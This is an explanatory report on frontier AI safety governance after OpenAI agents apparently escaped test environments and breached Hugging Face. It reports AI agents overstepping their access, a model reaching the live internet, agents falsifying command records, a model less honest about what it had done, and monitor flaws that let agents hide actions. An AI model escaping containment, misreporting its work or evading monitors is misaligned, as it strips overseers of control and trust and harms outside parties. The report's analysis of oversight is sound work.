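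OpenAI is also centralising its incident response, with clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It wants severe alerts to eventually shut down the activity automatically. In October, RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reported that the system could already do this for critical threats. Automatic shutdown would remove the delay while staff decide, but a false alarm would interrupt legitimate research before anyone had checked the alert.

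The 20% monitoring overhead applies only to the inference compute (the computing power used to run the models) that OpenAI monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total compute that is. If the company monitored half of its inference compute, the overhead would be about 10% of all its inference compute.

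Monitoring uses resources continuously, whereas a two-week halt takes up about 4% of a year's training time. The two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer concerned only with its own output might prefer an occasional accident and halt over permanent monitoring. Hugging Face would suffer much of the resulting harm.

### How well do the alarms work?

By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. It was also monitoring most work with models it considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Small detectors first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent can read the full transcript. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company also sends the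 reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the detectors do not flag, because it does not yet know how well they catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company reports that the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had taken the full 30 minutes to decide, they would still have had more than 29 hours left. In August, the company had claimed a lead of "more than a day".

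These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody had published an independent check. The replay may also overstate how well the monitors work. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour in this incident. If the replay used the improved monitor, its results are weaker evidence of how well the monitor would detect new kinds of behaviour.

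A real alert in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the live internet from an environment OpenAI had tried to isolate. OpenAI says its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Nobody outside the company appears to have verified these times either, and we can't tell from one detected escape how many others the monitors missed.

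In a pilot review, the outside groups METR and Redwood found flaws, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Agents may also falsify the record that a monitor reads. In about 7% of the July transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made some commands look different from the ones it actually ran. All the falsification they saw was small-scale, but more of it could make a behavioural trigger unreliable.

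### Halts without a capability finding

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. It later linked its two-week pause in reinforcement learning to the attack. But the August announcement also gives Astra's possible Critical rating as a reason for slowing down, so capability may have played some part in the pause.

The September halt is a clearer case. After the model reached the internet, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and fixed the new weaknesses they found. Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the halt began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had stopped work on other models because of one model's behaviour, which was sensible because a weakness in the training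 environment could have let them out as well.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. In November, OpenAI named the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or what result would allow its release.

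These decisions delayed OpenAI's training or ended its plans for a product, which few of the capability findings did. They are also good evidence that the company took the behaviour seriously. But no published threshold appears to have required any of them. OpenAI's leaders could have chosen a shorter halt, or none, if a rival had been about to release a better model.

### Why capability still matters

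Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that a model's abilities still determine how closely its developer needs to watch it. OpenAI mentions an AI from about a decade ago that cheated in a boat race by repeatedly circling to collect the same targets for points instead of trying to win. That didn't require an emergency response, but the same tendency is much more dangerous in a model that can break into another company's servers.

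OpenAI's new rules follow this reasoning, since they make monitoring compulsory at Sol's level and apply it to more of Astra's work. The July incident also partly supports the reply. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but not the evaluations involved in the incident. A rule that required monitoring for every model at Sol's level whenever it used tools would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

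Such a rule still depends on judging capability correctly, and Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated the research model. Comparing a new model with a named older one is probably easier than deciding whether it is High or Critical, so the developer can avoid some of these mistakes by setting a low capability threshold for monitoring.

But staff could not have used the capability rule to decide when to intervene, because the research model was about as capable on 7 July, before the attack, as on 11 July, during it. Capability is a good basis for deciding which models to monitor and how strictly, but the decision to stop a run has to depend on what the model does.

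### What a written behavioural threshold would need

A behavioural threshold should name events that staff can recognise quickly. They can check whether "an agent contacts an outside system without permission", but "misaligned behaviour" is too vague. The definition also has to allow for tests that invite dangerous actions. For example, it could permit an agent in a hacking test to attack its assigned target but nothing else.

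The developer then has to decide how often an event may happen. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. Suppose there are 30,000 runs and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious violation. The chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.9999<sup>30,000</sup> = 0.95

or 95%. A developer that halted all training after any serious violation would have to stop during almost every test of this size. To bring the chance down to 5%, it would need a model that commits a violation in only about one run in 600,000. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 1.8 million runs without a violation.

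Testing beforehand is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the developer also needs to contain the model and respond quickly. The threshold could set different responses for different events. The developer might stop only the run in which a model makes a single attempt to leave the test environment, but stop every run of the model if it gains access to another company's systems. A rising rate of less serious behaviour during training, such as probing outside the task, could trigger a review.

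The threshold also needs monitors in every setting where the model uses tools, and an estimate of how much they miss. Random samples and simulated attacks that the monitoring team does not know about in advance help with this estimate. The developer should be careful about using the alerts as a training signal, because a model might learn to avoid detection without giving up the behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has a section on this problem.

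Finally, the rule should state what must happen before work resumes. A developer could require staff to identify the cause, fix it and show that the fix works under attack. For the most serious cases, METR wants companies to investigate how a model's training and circumstances led to the behaviour, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the investigation. It also wants companies to log incidents systematically, which would give them better evidence for deciding which events should stop a run.

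## Who decides that a threshold is crossed, and who enforces the response?

Someone has to declare that a model has reached a threshold, whether for capability or behaviour. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models involved had met its Critical level for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the company's framework suggested that they had. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented but did not answer the question. Only OpenAI could make a finding of Critical, which could have required a halt in development.

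### Decisions inside the company

At OpenAI, staff summarise a model's test results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing. It then reviews a second report, on safeguards, and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

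The advisory group has no veto, and OpenAI's leaders can act without it because OpenAI's framework gives it no power to "filibuster". The leaders also appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, and they might not reappoint a member who often recommended long delays. But OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary, so a chief executive would find it hard to overrule the group in secret.

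In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage of a model's development "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. This wording does not commit the company to involving either body, even though the July attack happened during testing, long before any release decision.

Anthropic's policy requires two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, to approve going ahead, while OpenAI's requires only one. Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under the February 2025 edition of its framework, internal councils such as its AGI Safety Council had to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. At all three, the people who make the first decision work for the company that a delay would hurt.

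### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI reportedly did so at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and called it streamlining before a public share sale. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial the next day. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when the denial appeared.

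In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team, which matters because the risks are connected. For example, a model skilled at hacking might get around the monitoring meant to catch other dangers. The change may have made little difference if Jain or the advisory group looks at all the risks together. Otherwise, each specialist could reasonably conclude that a model was safe in their own field and miss a danger that involved two fields.

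### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI has also made promises about safety to two states. In October 2025, it finished restructuring as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, lists them and assesses how well OpenAI has complied. The main ones on safety are:

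- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit. It has a contractual right to approve actions related to safety, and it can require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the non-profit's board. At least one other director must do the same within a year.
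- The corporation must give the non-profit the staff and resources it needs, and publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

OpenAI can't drop these commitments by publishing a new version of its framework. There is also some evidence that the committee uses its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two model delays. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that management had not resisted. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or what worried the committee.

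The committee's independence is less certain. In September 2026, every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had not yet named the second independent director, who was due by late October. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, and the committee's members work part-time.

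OpenAI also has not published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval, so outsiders don't know whether the committee could have stopped the July tests, which did not involve a release. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as potentially non-compliant with the rule that directors consider only the mission. It bases this rating on the company's safety incidents, which are weak evidence of what the directors considered.

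### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some frameworks also let a developer relax its safeguards because of what a competitor does. OpenAI may do so if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
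- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This is a sensible response to careless rivals. The third condition should also prevent two companies with identical clauses from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither may go below the other's level. But a third company with no such clause could release a model with almost no safeguards, and OpenAI would then need only slightly stronger ones. The first condition would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

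When OpenAI's advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this has influenced a decision. Anthropic's duty to delay depends on its competitors too.

### Why a company might continue

An example with invented numbers shows why such clauses are attractive. Two companies have each built a model that crosses a threshold, and each must decide whether to pause. In the table, the first number in each pair is the company's gain and the second is its rival's.

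| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Company continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 5 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. Continuing is therefore better for the company whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

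Now suppose that a regulator charges a penalty, *P*, to any company that continues. Pausing is the better choice against a rival that pauses if

3 > 5 − *P*, which means *P* > 2

and against a rival that continues if

0 > 1 − *P*, which means *P* > 1

A penalty above 2 therefore makes pausing better in both cases, but it has to apply to both companies. If only one faces it, that company pauses and gets nothing while its rival gets 5.

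To compare this with real fines, suppose the two points between 3 and 5 represent an extra $200 million that a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain by continuing while a rival pauses. The penalty would have to exceed that amount, which is 1% of its revenue, to deter the company. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would need to prove more than 200 violations. The EU's maximum for a company of this size is $600 million, which would be enough if the company expected a better than one-in-three chance of having to pay it.

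The example assumes that a company can be punished for continuing, but in California this is true only if the company's own framework forbids it. The example also assumes that continuing alone is attractive. A developer that feared a catastrophe might value it at less than 3. If that developer trusted its rival to pause, a smaller penalty, or none, would then be enough to make it pause too.

### Are the promises clear enough to enforce?

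A company can be penalised for breaking its framework only if outsiders can tell what the framework requires. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies on this and other points in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is responsible. The researchers published a score, quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

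Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of their shortfall with measures that other developers already used. The difference between combined best practice and the median company was largest in governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%.

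Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause, and often did not make clear who had the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere mentioned a similar role, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored zero on this measure. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

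The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective and that they checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. They took their standard from earlier work led by one of their co-authors. Scores can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its top-scoring policy two months later.

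### The first allegations under SB 53

The Midas Project soon tried to use California's SB 53 to hold OpenAI to its framework. In February 2026, it alleged that the company had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model at that level, such as protection against deception or sabotage, and the Midas Project saw no sign of them.

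*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex could not, according to OpenAI's tests and its advisory group. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

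The framework's text partly supports OpenAI. Its description of the cyber risk mentions long-range autonomy, and it accepts evidence that a model can't act autonomously as one way to meet the safeguard standard. But the column that lists the required safeguards requires them before large-scale internal use, with no exception for models that lack this autonomy. The critics' reading therefore seems better, although OpenAI might have met the requirement anyway if its tests of autonomy were good enough. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, and doing so would have left less to dispute.

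California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no known public ruling or fine over the release. The same complaint would be harder to bring today, because SB 53 now holds OpenAI to a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May.

The Midas Project has used that document too. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. The complaint covers GPT-5.6, its preview and GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. None of their system cards gave the tiers that the new framework describes. OpenAI denied any breach and pointed to the assessments it had published under its Preparedness Framework,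 which has no separate category for loss of control.

This complaint may also depend on OpenAI's wording. The company undertakes to estimate risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. A court would have to decide whether that leaves it free to omit them. Johnston had called it "especially embarrassing" to break a law that lets a company choose its own plan, but the same freedom lets a company word its plan so that a breach is difficult to prove.

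### California's lawsuit

The states have had more success taking OpenAI to court under older laws. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued the company on 16 November.

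California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. His office says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state is suing both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it and is responsible for overseeing safety. Bonta's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

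OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But according to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a state with subpoena power has had trouble finding out what happened.

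Bonta wants $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). At that rate, it would take 80,000 violations to reach the $200 million in the earlier example. He has also asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, which could matter more. The amount given up would grow with the company's gains, so it addresses the incentive more directly than a fixed fine. Any order would come late, since Bonta sued four months after the attack and a judgment may take much longer.

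### Embedded evaluators so far

An evaluator working inside a company could notice a problem sooner than a court could. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, but it is hard to tell how far it has done so. Published accounts mostly describe temporary projects, such as METR's study of research at Anthropic and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

These projects produced information that the companies had not published themselves, which is a good reason to want more of them. But a visiting evaluator examines a question that the company has agreed to open up, while a permanent evaluator with an employee's access could find a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. Whether that would help depends on the terms of the arrangement, which outsiders would need to see. They would need to know whether the evaluator could tell the public or a regulator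 if it found that a model had crossed a threshold and the company disagreed, and whether the company could end the arrangement. Without protection on both points, an evaluator would have little more independence than OpenAI's advisory group.

Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Common definitions would make it easier to compare the companies' findings. But the developers would help write the rules for their own models, so the body would need members who don't depend on them.

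### Should the company or an outsider decide?

Supporters of company judgement argue that developers know their models best. Outsiders often rely on information from the company, as METR did when it used OpenAI's benchmark scores to assess GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff can also notice problems that no threshold covers. OpenAI researchers found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor was, and the company cancelled the release without being ordered to.

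Even people inside the company may lack this knowledge. According to a press report quoted in the attorneys general's letter, OpenAI ran so many tests at once that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. In June, OpenAI's responders traced the suspicious activity to the right test but let the test continue.

Speed is the better argument for letting developers act on their own. OpenAI says that when a model reached the internet during training in September, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. No outside regulator could have reviewed it that quickly, and making staff wait for permission to stop a run would be dangerous.

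Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is rarely so urgent. OpenAI took 26 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a finding that Astra was Critical. An outside assessor with access to the evidence could have reviewed it in that time, or at least stated publicly that the question was still open. There is also time for outside review before work restarts after a halt, when the company is under pressure to resume and waiting a few more days creates no new danger.

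Outside control has its own risks. An assessor who depends on a company for access may become reluctant to criticise it, and an official may have political reasons to pursue one developer and ignore another. Regulators can also be wrong, and they don't bear the losses from an unnecessary delay. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help with political bias and regulators' mistakes. Under outside control, a company could still stop a run immediately without approval, but it would need someone else's agreement to restart it.
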